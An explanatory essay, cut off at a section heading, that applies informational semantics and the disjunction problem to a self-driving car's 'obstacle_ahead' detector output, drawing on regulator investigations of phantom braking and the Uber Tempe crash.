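# Informational semantics and the disjunction problem for neural detector outputs

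## What is a detector symbol, and why might its meaning be in doubt?

Informational semantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind on which a physical state gets its meaning from what it regularly occurs with in the world. For example, a pattern of brain activity means "dog" because dogs cause it. The philosophers Dennis Stampe, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed these theories in the 1970s and 1980s. The best-known difficulty with informational semantics is the disjunction problem. A fox in poor light may cause the same brain activity as a dog. The theories have trouble explaining why the activity then means "dog" and is mistaken, rather than meaning "dog or fox" and being correct.

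An automated vehicle may use a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, to process camera images and set an output called "obstacle_ahead". This output is a detector symbol, which is a discrete output of a perception network that later software treats as a true-or-false statement. Shadows and drifting plastic bags sometimes trigger it. Engineers call those cases errors, but if a symbol means whatever it regularly occurs with, it is not obvious that they are errors.

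### From the road to the controller

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, describe an autonomous vehicle as a loop made up of a sensor, a perception network, a controller, and the dynamics, meaning how the vehicle's state changes in response to a command. The sensor turns a scene, say a crate lying in the lane, into data, such as the grid of numbers that makes up an image. One scene can give many images, depending on light and weather, so Watson and colleagues model the sensor as a function from each state of the system to a probability distribution over readings. The network computes an estimate from one reading, the controller computes a command from the estimate, the vehicle moves, and the sensor takes its next reading.

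An object detector proposes rectangles in the image and gives each a confidence score. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step as a filter that keeps only the detections whose score exceeds a threshold *c*. If a rectangle in the vehicle's path passes the filter, the software sets "obstacle_ahead" to true. Engineers choose the threshold, and in most systems it stays fixed, though *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) proposes lowering it for poor images to miss fewer pedestrians.

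The choice of threshold can greatly change a detector's errors. Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, fitted a golf cart with an emergency-braking system in which radar locates a target and a camera check confirms it. The check, which is simpler than a neural network, counts the edge pixels in the patch of image where the radar reports something, and passes if their share of the patch reaches a threshold. On 317 labelled patches, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without, the 2.5 per cent threshold that the team deployed gave 1 missed obstacle and 80 false alarms, while a threshold of 8 per cent gave 29 missed obstacles and 24 false alarms.

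The controller is the last component in the chain. A controller is formally verified when a mathematical proof shows that its behaviour meets a written specification, given a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. In this example, it receives only the symbol, not the image or the score. Controllers usually take the perception module's label as ground truth and act on it, as Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) state explicitly of their own controller in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*.

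### Tokens, content and errors

A token of the symbol is one occasion on which the software sets the symbol to true. The symbol's content is what it represents as being the case, which determines the conditions under which a token is true or false. Its extension is the set of situations to which it correctly applies. If the content is "there is an obstacle ahead", the extension is the set of all situations with an obstacle ahead.

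A false alarm is a token that occurs when there is no obstacle, and a miss is an obstacle that produces no token. Engineers count both by comparing the output with a ground-truth label, which is a person's or an instrument's judgment of what was there. Feifel and colleagues count a miss when no detection overlaps a labelled pedestrian closely enough, and a false positive when a detection has no labelled pedestrian left to match. These counts do not depend on any view about meaning. A false alarm is a disagreement between the output and the label, but whether the token is false, in the way a statement is false, depends on the content of the symbol. If the content were "obstacle or bag", a token caused by a bag would be true, though engineers would still count it as a false alarm.

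The table below describes an imaginary detector used as the example throughout. The figures are invented. A drifting bag does not count as an obstacle, since a car can safely drive through it.

| What the situation holds | Situations | Tokens of "obstacle_ahead" | Share with a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |
| Only a shadow | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Only a drifting bag | 100 | 99 | 99% |
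| A clear road | 6,900 | 0 | 0% |
| All situations | 10,000 | 1,179 | 11.8% |

There are 199 false alarms and 20 misses, and about 83 per cent of the tokens occur when an obstacle is present. Shadows are common but seldom set the symbol. Bags are rare, but they nearly always set it, slightly more dependably than obstacles do. This is a problem for any theory that identifies a symbol's meaning with its most dependable cause.

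### The crude causal theory

The simplest informational theory, which Fodor called the crude causal theory, is that a symbol means whatever causes it. As Cummins (1989) summarizes it in the chapter *Covariance II*, each token of a symbol denotes its own cause, and the symbol as a type expresses the property whose instances reliably cause its tokens.

*Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor 1984) describes the advantages of a causal account over the older view that representations resemble what they represent. Resemblance is symmetrical, whereas a symbol can stand for a crate without the crate standing for the symbol. Causation is asymmetrical, as representation is. It also singles out particular things, since only one of two crates that look exactly alike may have caused a given token. Because causation is part of the natural order if anything is, a theory built on it does not need an interpreter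 to supply the meaning.

As Fodor argues, the crude theory leaves no room for error. Suppose a symbol has a certain truth condition, the state of affairs that would make it true, because that state of affairs causes it. Only what actually occurs can cause anything, so whenever the truth condition causes a token, the token is true. For example, a bag caused 99 of the tokens. On the crude theory, each of them means that there is a bag, and each is true because there was a bag to cause it.

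Infallible meaning of this sort exists. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, called it natural meaning. We cannot say, for example, that certain spots meant measles but that the patient did not have measles. Smoke means fire in the same way, because if there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. Grice contrasted this with the bell on a bus, where three rings mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake and there are seats left. A symbol that later software treats as true or false needs the bell's kind of meaning, which survives mistakes. Causal theories start with natural meaning and try to build from it a kind of meaning that allows a symbol to be false.

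The bell has derived content, which is content that people assign to a thing, as they do to a road sign. Causal theories try to explain original content, which a state has without anyone interpreting it or assigning it content.

### The disjunction problem

An obvious repair is to assign meaning to the symbol type according to its usual cause. Obstacles caused 980 of the 1,179 tokens, so on this view the symbol means "obstacle". The other 199 tokens, which Fodor would call "wild", also mean "obstacle" and are false.

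Fodor considered this repair in 1984 and rejected it because wild tokens have causes too. Let S be the usual cause and T the other cause. The theorist says that the symbol means S because its tokens correlate with S. But they correlate better with "S or T", which covers all the tokens. By the theorist's own standard, then, the symbol means "S or T". In the example, "obstacle" fits only 980 of the 1,179 tokens, but "obstacle or shadow or bag" fits them all, so if the symbol has this disjunctive content, none of its tokens are wild or false.

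This is the disjunction problem, a phrase Fodor uses in that paper. The problem itself is slightly older, and Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, find its essence in Dretske's 1983 work. They also quote a later formulation by Fodor, from 1987, which shows that a theorist cannot simply ban disjunctions, because some symbols do have disjunctive content. A network might have a symbol that means "vehicle or pedestrian", which is correct whether a lorry or a child sets it. Another symbol might mean "vehicle" and respond to children by mistake. Both symbols could have the same causes, so a theory of content has to explain what makes them different.

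Since 1,900 of the 2,000 shadows leave "obstacle_ahead" off, one might object that shadows hardly cause it at all. Cummins has a reply to this sort of objection, which is that an unreliable cause becomes reliable once it is described in enough detail. Shadows of one particular shape and darkness, at one particular angle to the camera, may set the symbol every time, and on the crude theory those shadows then belong to its content. This reply fills the content with odd conditions that nobody would have listed in advance. A theorist with an independent reason to exclude such conditions could resist it, but the crude theory supplies no such reason. The objection also doesn't apply to the bag, because 99 bags in 100 set the symbol without any further description.

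The theory also makes meaning easy to change. When Akula and colleagues compared their two thresholds, one gave 80 false alarms and the other gave 24. If a symbol means whatever causes it, changing the threshold changed what the camera check's output meant, even though nobody had decided to give it a new meaning.

Researchers still run into the problem, partly because much work in machine learning uses the word "representation" in a sense close to the crude theory. In this sense, which Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe in *Use and usability*, any internal state that depends statistically on a condition represents that condition. They imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that the visual system has misrepresented the object's location. Yet the wearer's internal states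 carry just as much information about the scene as those of someone without the glasses, so the amount of information gives no basis for calling one case an error. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply Fodor's problem to recent claims that large models converge on a single representation of reality. They object that such claims rest on measures of covariance, which cannot explain why a state represents one thing and not another.

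### The missed obstacles

The 20 obstacles without tokens create a problem too, just as the tokens without obstacles did. Fodor's own statement of the crude theory requires that all instances of a property cause the symbol. This looks far too strong, since many cats never cause anyone to think "cat". According to Cummins, the word "all" is there because without it, a symbol that only some cats cause would seem to mean only those cats.

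Suppose that the 20 missed obstacles are all low and grey. The tokens then fit "obstacle of the kinds the detector catches" as well as they fit "obstacle". The narrower content has an advantage, since every situation that satisfies it produces a token. With that content, the detector made no error in the 20 cases, because the symbol stayed off when nothing of the relevant kind was there. A defender of the theory can say that any obstacle would set the symbol if it had a fair chance. But this defence is circular unless someone can explain what a fair chance is without relying on what the symbol means, and Cummins doubts that anyone can.

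If we widen the symbol's content to include the false alarms and narrow it to exclude the misses, the symbol comes to mean "whatever sets this symbol". It can then never be false, and it gives the controller no usable information about the road.

### Lookalikes, interference and links in the chain

A causal theory therefore needs a principle that separates the causes that fix content from the causes that do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, by Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, sorts the unwanted causes into kinds, and three of these carry over to a detector. (The remaining one, a spoken question that brings dogs to mind, has no counterpart in a network whose only input is a camera.)

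Lookalikes are the most familiar unintended causes of a symbol. Adams and Aizawa give the example of a fox seen at a distance or in bad light; for the detector, the lookalikes are shadows and bags. A theorist may hope to exclude them by counting only what causes the symbol in normal conditions. This is somewhat plausible for the fox, because good light and a clear view would remove the confusion. It is less promising for shadows, because bright sun casts them and is a normal condition for driving.

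Interference differs in that it can trigger the detector even when nothing in the scene looks like an obstacle. The encyclopedia entry gives LSD, microelectrodes and brain tumours as examples, and the equivalents for a detector are sensor faults and patterns crafted to push the score over the threshold. The table has no row for these, but each would add another item to the disjunction. Normal conditions seem better suited to excluding them, if we can define what is normal without first assuming what the symbol is supposed to mean.

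The links in the causal chain are the hardest to dismiss, because they are present even when everything works. A crate always sets the symbol by way of an image. The distality problem is to explain why a symbol is about the object at the far end of the causal chain, here an obstacle on the road, and not about a nearer link, such as a certain kind of image in the camera. Roche and Sober trace the problem back at least to the philosopher David Armstrong in 1968 and to Dretske in 1981.

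Roche and Sober have good reason to distinguish the problem of links in the causal chain from the disjunction problem, although many discussions, including the encyclopedia entry, treat the first as a case of the second. "Obstacle or shadow" is a logically weaker description than "obstacle" of what is on the road at a single time. The image is a separate event that occurs after the obstacle arrives and before the token is produced. The chain also extends back before the obstacle, to the lorry that shed the crate, but the symbol does not mean that a lorry has shed its load.

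The image is a strong rival because all 1,179 tokens followed an image that scored above the threshold, and every such image produced a token. No condition on the road matches the symbol so closely. The image content also doesn't look like an artificial disjunction, since "an image that scores above the threshold" is a single condition. A theorist who gets rid of "obstacle or shadow or bag" by requiring one condition that fits all the tokens will probably end up with the image. Then, once again, no token counts as an error, because even a shadow sets the symbol by producing an image that scores above the threshold.

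The same ambiguity arises in neuroscience. Baker and colleagues point to cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. If representing something only requires carrying information about it, such a cell simultaneously represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects in the world and a small element of texture. That may be harmless for some scientific purposes, but a braking system has to stop for objects, whatever their images look like.

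Adams and Aizawa report that there is no generally accepted way to separate the causes that fix a symbol's content from its other causes. The recurring objection is that proposals tacitly assume the notion of meaning they were supposed to explain.

### The question for a proof

Engineers have also begun to ask for a symbol's meaning in writing, even though the people who wrote "obstacle_ahead" knew what they wanted it to mean. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the interface between a neural network and the symbolic software behind it should specify not only an output format but also what the exchanged information means, how uncertain it is and in what conditions it is likely to hold. This is meant to stop later components from treating uncertain predictions as "unquestionable symbolic facts".

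The worry is most serious when the component that uses the label has been proved correct. Badithela and colleagues describe a car approaching a stretch of pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. One requirement is that the car stop just before that point if a pedestrian is there. This requirement depends on whether there is actually a pedestrian, but the controller receives only the detector's label. They note that the usual guarantee of correctness relies heavily on the assumption that perception is perfect.

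Suppose engineers prove that the vehicle will always brake in time when "obstacle_ahead" is true. Most people would read this as a theorem about obstacles, but if the symbol's content is really "an obstacle of the kinds the detector catches, or a shadow or bag that sets it off", the theorem also covers those shadows and bags, and it leaves out the obstacles the detector misses.

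## What besides obstacles sets off real detectors?

Real cars sometimes brake with nothing in their way, and shadows seem to be one of the causes. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Teslas that slowed suddenly on open roads, known as phantom braking. The investigation covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates, according to NHTSA's closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Typically, a car with its cruise control engaged lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many of the complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla.

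The complaints do not prove that shadows were to blame. Sunny roads nearly always have shadows, so a driver looking for an explanation will find a shadow to blame. But NHTSA found that some of the data coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. That fits the shadow explanation, since shadows don't reflect radar and the older cars could check the camera against a second sensor. Tesla changed the relevant software in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Publicity had increased the number of complaints, so some of this fall may reflect fading attention.

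The reports also don't give a false-alarm rate. There was about one report for every 27 cars, but calculating a rate like the example's 5 per cent for shadows would also require the number of shadows that the cars crossed without braking, which nobody counted.

A second investigation concerns automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision seems imminent. In January 2025 the agency moved its inquiry into 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports to a more advanced stage, but had apparently not published a result by early December 2026. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists 475 reports of braking with no apparent obstruction, three of them involving an alleged crash. Honda responded that some customers may not have understood the system and its limitations. Many owners reported that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. So the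 people involved disagreed about whether the braking was an error.

In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles for braking too early, usually when there was something ahead. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), the camera software was too sensitive to how close the car was to objects in front and could brake sooner than the driver expected. Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four of cars struck from behind, with four alleged injuries. It described the software as "conservatively tuned" and is retuning it. The camera may have correctly detected a vehicle ahead, and the mistake, if there was one, was braking for it.

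### The harmless scenes in the US braking rule

Carmakers now fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all new US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds under a voluntary commitment, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A federal rule issued in 2024, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, also sets performance tests. It requires a car to avoid hitting a dummy vehicle and a dummy pedestrian, and not to brake hard in two other scenes.

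In one test, a steel trench plate of the kind road crews use to cover holes lies flat in the car's path. It is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, the car drives through a gap of about 4.5 metres between two parked dummy vehicles. The car approaches each scene at 80 kilometres per hour in daylight, and the test driver brakes in some runs but not in others. The car fails if its automatic braking system adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) or more to any deceleration from the driver's braking.

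Neither scene includes a shadow or a plastic bag, and the test conditions exclude debris on the road, rain, fog and driving towards a low sun. A car could therefore pass both tests and still brake for every plastic bag. The tests also measure braking, not detection. A car may sound its collision warning at the trench plate and still pass, so its detector could set "obstacle_ahead" there as long as the controller did not brake hard in response.

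NHTSA amended the rule in November 2024, but the changes concerned warning signals, an error in one pedestrian test and superfluous wording about lead vehicles. Both false-activation tests were still in the regulations in August 2026. Carmakers' main trade group has challenged the rule in court. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, describe the case as on hold while the government reconsiders. In late November 2026 the agency proposed moving the compliance date from September 2029 to September 2031 because, its administrator said, the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

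### Lookalikes, harmless objects and disturbances

These cases differ in what was actually on the road, and the difference matters for any theory of what the symbol means.

Lookalikes share visible cues with obstacles, but nothing solid is there. A shadow can be dark and sharp-edged like a low object, and a network may have learned to rely on those cues. Another sensor, or a second look from closer range, can often show that the lane is empty.

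Some detections are set off by harmless objects, which are real but don't require the car to brake. Examples are the trench plate, the parked cars on either side of a gap, and the vehicle that a Hyundai is following at a safe distance. The drifting bag is another, though it may also look like something more solid. A better sensor alone would not remove these false alarms, because it would only confirm that the object exists. They are errors if the symbol means "something the car must not hit", but not if it means "physical object ahead". The makers' labelling instructions may or may not settle which meaning is correct. If the symbol means "physical object ahead", the imaginary detector has 100 false alarms instead of 199, because all 99 tokens caused by bags become true.

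Disturbances are interference with the sensor or the software. In 2018, Uber was testing a fleet of Volvos fitted with its own driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that Volvo's radars and the ones Uber added worked on the same frequencies. Both companies thought this made the radars highly likely to misinterpret signals. This was one of two reasons Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The other was that the brakes had no way to rank commands from two systems. Because the interference was predicted and not recorded as a false alarm, the evidence for disturbances is weaker than the evidence for needless braking in general.

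### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Her case shows how hard it can be even to say what counts as a miss. The NTSB reconstructed what the system had computed from its recorded data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
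| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system detected her more than five seconds before the impact and tracked her until then. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily into the car's lane. A symbol meaning "something is there" would have been correct throughout, one meaning "pedestrian" would have wrongly stayed off, and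 one meaning "obstacle on a collision course" would have come on more than four seconds late.

When the software detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the human operator took over. The engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for a very abrupt change in braking. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this pause, which it called action suppression, because the system might identify hazards that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres to avoid them. The pause began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car covered about 19 metres during it. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact. The operator,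 who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The shifting classifications caused more of the delay than the pause did, having already used up over four seconds. Still, the NTSB found that preventing emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made the tests more dangerous. Volvo later simulated its own system, which had been disabled, on 20 versions of the woman's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably the best the system could have done.

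Other failures to respond are less well documented. Another Uber car had earlier hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane, but the crash alone does not show whether the detector missed the bollard or the controller misjudged the gap. From October 2024 to March 2026, regulators carried out a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Teslas after collisions in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the suspected defect as a failure to detect that the system's own performance had degraded and to warn the driver properly. A degraded detector's symbol can be off either because the road is clear or because the detector cannot see the road, and a controller that receives only the symbol cannot distinguish the two cases.

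### Why engineers cannot remove both kinds of error

The pause in Uber's software traded time for certainty. A confidence threshold involves a similar trade between misses and false alarms. Let *h(c)* be the share of obstacles that score above the threshold *c*, and *f(c)* the share of obstacle-free situations that do. The miss rate is then 1 − *h(c)*, and the false-alarm rate is *f(c)*. Raising *c* can remove detections but never add them, so neither *h* nor *f* can rise. A higher threshold therefore never reduces misses, and a lower one never reduces false alarms.

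On the labelled image patches from Akula and colleagues' golf cart, raising the threshold from 2.5 to 8 per cent cut the false-alarm rate from 51 to 15 per cent but increased the miss rate from 0.6 to 18 per cent. A modern neural network should do much better than this simple check, but raising its threshold also reduces false alarms and increases misses.

The better threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. On those patches, the higher threshold removed 56 false alarms and added 28 misses, so it was better only if a miss was less than twice as bad as a false alarm. About half of the patches held an obstacle, which is far more than a car would normally meet. If only one patch in ten did, the same error rates would mean about 18 fewer false alarms for each added miss. The rarer obstacles are, the stronger the case for a high threshold, even though a single miss can kill someone.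 False alarms can also cause crashes, such as those in which Hyundais were hit from behind.

A threshold also works better against some causes than others. In the imaginary detector, only 5 per cent of shadows score high enough to set the symbol, and a slightly higher threshold might exclude most of those, though the detector would miss a few more obstacles. Bags pass the present threshold as often as obstacles do. If that stays roughly true at higher thresholds, any threshold that excludes most bags will also exclude most obstacles.

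## What does the symbol mean if meaning is information?

No threshold makes "obstacle_ahead" a perfect sign of an obstacle. Engineers can tolerate that, but it is awkward for Fred Dretske's theory of content, which relies on perfect signs. Dretske published the theory in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) and condensed it in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske 1983).

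### Dretske's definition

Dretske started from the mathematical theory of communication, which measures information in bits. Throwing a fair die reduces six equally likely results to one, which generates about 2.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 6. The theory also measures how much of this information reaches a receiver, which depends on how closely conditions at the two ends covary. These quantities are averages over all the signals a channel might transmit. Content cannot be an average, since there is no mean of the news that your grandmother has had a stroke and the news that your daughter is getting married. Dretske therefore kept the theory's conditional probabilities and used them to define what a single signal carries.

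A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Here *s* is the thing at the source, such as the stretch of road ahead, and *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about it. The second condition excludes anything that was certain before the signal arrived. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol, given the reading, is 1. The information a signal carries also depends on *k*. In chess, the message that a knight is not on one square carries the information that it is on another only for a player who knows that other pieces occupy the remaining squares it could have reached.

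The probabilities must also reflect a lawful connection. If two telephones ring at the same moments for years by coincidence, neither ring carries information about the other. The counts in the imaginary detector's table therefore matter only as evidence of how the detector would behave in other situations of the same kinds. For this example, we treat the shares in the table as the true probabilities.

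### Why the probability must be 1

Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough for a token to carry information. A token might then give a probability of 0.91 that something is in the lane and 0.91 that it is solid, but less than 0.9 that something solid is in the lane. It would carry each piece of information without carrying the two together, which Dretske finds unacceptable.

Passing information along a chain causes a similar difficulty. Dretske accepts the xerox principle that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. If the standard were a probability of 0.9, each of two links could pass at 0.91 while the probability across both fell below 0.9, so C would not carry the information that A. A perception system is such a chain, running from the scene to the image, the score, the symbol and the controller.

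Dretske's last reason is that any probability threshold below 1 would be arbitrary. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know that a ball drawn at random is red, and he sees no reason to suppose that you have the information that it is.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objected that this describes an idealized world. Physicists who count particles expect some false alarms and some misses from their counters, and it would be absurd to conclude that their experiments convey no information. Suppes was also untroubled by the arguments about combining and copying, since a conclusion that rests on many uncertain premises is less certain than any one of them, and information does decay as people pass it on.

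Suppes is right about instruments, and his point applies to detectors, but his examples do not settle what an imperfect signal is about. In the imaginary detector, a token raises the probability of an obstacle from 10 to 83 per cent and the probability of a bag from 1 to about 8 per cent. Anyone who relaxes Dretske's requirement needs another statistical rule to choose between obstacle and bag as the token's meaning.

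### The most specific information

A signal normally carries many pieces of information at once. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. Similarly, the sound of a doorbell may carry both the information that the bell is ringing and the information that someone has pressed the button. Dretske calls the second piece of information in each example nested in the first. He needs a rule for choosing one piece as the content.

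Dretske's rule uses "digital" in an unusual sense. In *Sensation and Perception* (Dretske 1981), an extract from the book, a signal carries the information that *s* is *F* in digital form if it carries no information about *s* beyond what is nested in *s*'s being *F*. The digital information is thus the most specific information the signal carries about *s*, and the signal carries the rest in analog form. The statement "the cup has coffee in it" carries that fact digitally, whereas a photograph carries it in analog form because it also shows the size of the cup and roughly how much coffee is left. In the chapter after *Covariance II*, Cummins summarizes the theory as saying that the content of a cognitive state is the information it carries that is nested in no other information it carries.

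Dretske illustrates the change from analog to digital with a device much like a thresholded detector. A speedometer registers any whole speed from 0 to 99 miles per hour and feeds a converter that sounds one of four tones, to warn a learner driver when to change gear. The third tone, for example, sounds at every speed from 25 to 49. The speedometer's pointer carries about 6.65 bits of information, but the tone carries only 2. Dretske argues that this loss makes the device a classifier, because classifying inputs requires treating some different inputs as the same. A detector's confidence score corresponds to the pointer, and its symbol to the tone.

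Given an "obstacle_ahead" token, the probability of an obstacle is 980/1,179, or about 0.83, so the token does not carry the information that there is an obstacle. Adding only shadows or only bags raises the probability to about 0.92. "Obstacle or shadow or bag" has a probability of 1 given a token and 0.31 without one, so it meets both conditions of the definition, and no narrower combination of rows in the table does. On Dretske's rule, this disjunction is the symbol's content, and all 1,179 tokens are true.

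The rule also applies to descriptions beyond those in the rows. It selects "shadow of the sort that sets the symbol" over "shadow" because the first is more specific. The content then fits the detector's behaviour exactly, as it does under the crude causal theory.

The same result holds for any other detector. If a condition has a probability of 1 given a token of a symbol, the token never occurs without that condition, so a symbol with that condition as its content has no false tokens. Dretske accepts this about information; he says false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, and he allows for this by requiring the perfect correlation only during a learning period.

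The theory has an even stranger consequence when the symbol is off. The symbol is off in 8,821 situations, and 20 of them hold an obstacle. The probability that there is no obstacle is therefore about 0.998, not 1, so the symbol's being off does not carry the information that the lane is free of obstacles. It does not even rule out any row of the table, because some obstacles, some shadows and one bag also leave the symbol off. Yet a communication engineer would think highly of this detector, because uncertainty about whether there is an obstacle is 0.47 bits per situation in the example, and the symbol removes 0.37 of them on average. Dretske's account of what the detector's outputs carry therefore leaves out most of what makes it useful.

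### Holding the sun and the wind fixed

No instrument seems able to meet the standard of a probability of 1, since the spring in a voltmeter could weaken or a prankster could interfere with the needle. Dretske replies that anyone working out what a channel transmits has to treat some things as settled. He calls this stable background the channel conditions and gives departures from it a probability of zero. He compares this with calling a refrigerator empty, which makes sense only if we do not count dust and molecules as things.

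Perhaps low sun and drifting bags are departures of this kind. If we remove every situation with only a shadow or only a bag, 7,900 situations remain. The symbol is set in 980 of them, always with an obstacle present, so it now carries the information that there is an obstacle. If this fixes its content permanently, a token that a shadow later causes will be false.

But the same method can yield almost any answer. Suppose we instead hold fixed that there are no obstacles and no bags. In the remaining 8,900 situations, the symbol occurs 100 times, always with a shadow, so it carries the information that there is a shadow. Nobody would choose these conditions, but only because everyone already assumes the symbol is about obstacles.

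Dretske limits channel conditions to those that are stable and enduring. A clean lens and a working image sensor qualify, so his reply deals fairly well with sensor faults. Shadows do not qualify, because they appear alone in a fifth of the situations and belong to the scene the detector is supposed to report on, not to the equipment that carries the report. Bags are much rarer, but one of Dretske's own examples shows that rarity isn't enough to rule them out. You see Jimmy come through the door, but he has a twin, Johnny, who hardly ever gets home so early. Dretske holds that you lack the information that it is Jimmy as long as Johnny remains a relevant possibility.

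Dretske admits "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what makes a possibility relevant, and argues that our ordinary concept of knowledge contains the same element. This is a reasonable defence of a theory of knowledge but a much weaker defence of a theory of original content, because what the symbol means would depend on which variations somebody had decided to ignore.

Many causal theories use a similar strategy, which Boghossian describes in *Naturalizing Content*. They define a situation in which only the thing a symbol refers to can cause it, and they let the causes in that situation fix the meaning. The theorist has to specify the situation without mentioning what the symbol means. "A road with nothing on it that could be mistaken for an obstacle" fails this requirement because it mentions obstacles, which are what the symbol is supposed to mean.

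Suppose someone does find an acceptable list of conditions, such as even light, no loose litter and a clean lens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor raised two further objections in 1984. The first is that the content may now be "obstacle in even light with no loose litter" instead of "obstacle". While the conditions hold, the two descriptions fit the same situations. Each is nested in the other, so Dretske's preference for the most specific information cannot decide between them. They differ when a crate lies in the road at sunset and sets the symbol. The token is then true if the symbol means "obstacle", but false if even light is part of the content.

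Fodor's other objection is more damaging. Even if the symbol means "obstacle" in good conditions, nothing yet explains why it should keep that meaning in bad ones. One could equally hold that it means "obstacle" at noon and "obstacle or shadow" in the evening, since that is what it covaries with then. All 199 false alarms in the example occur in bad conditions. Unless the meaning carries over to those conditions, none of those tokens is false, and idealizing has not solved the disjunction problem.

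### Many images, one symbol

So far *s* has been the road, but the definition gives no reason to prefer the road to the image. If *s* is the image, we can say what information a token carries without any idealization, because every token follows an image that scored above the threshold.

Dretske has a test that excludes causes further back than the object. The blog discussion *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* quotes his example of a doorbell. Hearing the bell carries information about the button only because the two are connected. If a short circuit makes the bell ring at random, the experience still carries information about the bell but no longer about the button. Dretske concludes that the experience represents the bell in a primary way and the button only in a secondary way. By the same reasoning, if a lorry sheds a crate, a token could carry information about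 the lorry only by way of the crate. But Dretske saw that this test does not exclude causes nearer than the object. The experience carries information about the bell only by way of the eardrum, so the eardrum seems to be represented in a more primary way than the bell.

For the eardrum, Dretske appeals to perceptual constancy, the tendency of an object to seem the same size, shape or colour while the light reaching the eye varies greatly. A friend who walks away casts a smaller and smaller image on the retina but doesn't seem to shrink. Since many different patterns on the retina lead to the same experience, the experience carries no information about which of them occurred. The friend's height stays the same, so Dretske takes the experience to represent that height.

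A detector with one camera already does something similar. A crate 20 metres away in bright sun and the same crate 60 metres away under cloud produce very different images, and both can set the symbol, so no particular image has a probability of 1 given a token of the symbol.

In the comments on the blog post, the philosopher Dan Ryder objects that this excludes only particular images. The whole set of images that trigger a state, joined by "or", covaries with that state at least as well as the distant object does. For "obstacle_ahead" the set covaries better, because given a token of the symbol, the probability that one of these images is present is 1, compared with 0.83 for an obstacle.

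Peter Schulte, who also relies on constancy, would choose the most natural normal cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, finds this plausible but ad hoc. The criterion may not even favour a cause on the road, because crates, children and parked cars have little in common except that a car must not hit them, which makes "obstacle" nearly disjunctive too.

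### Adding a second sensor

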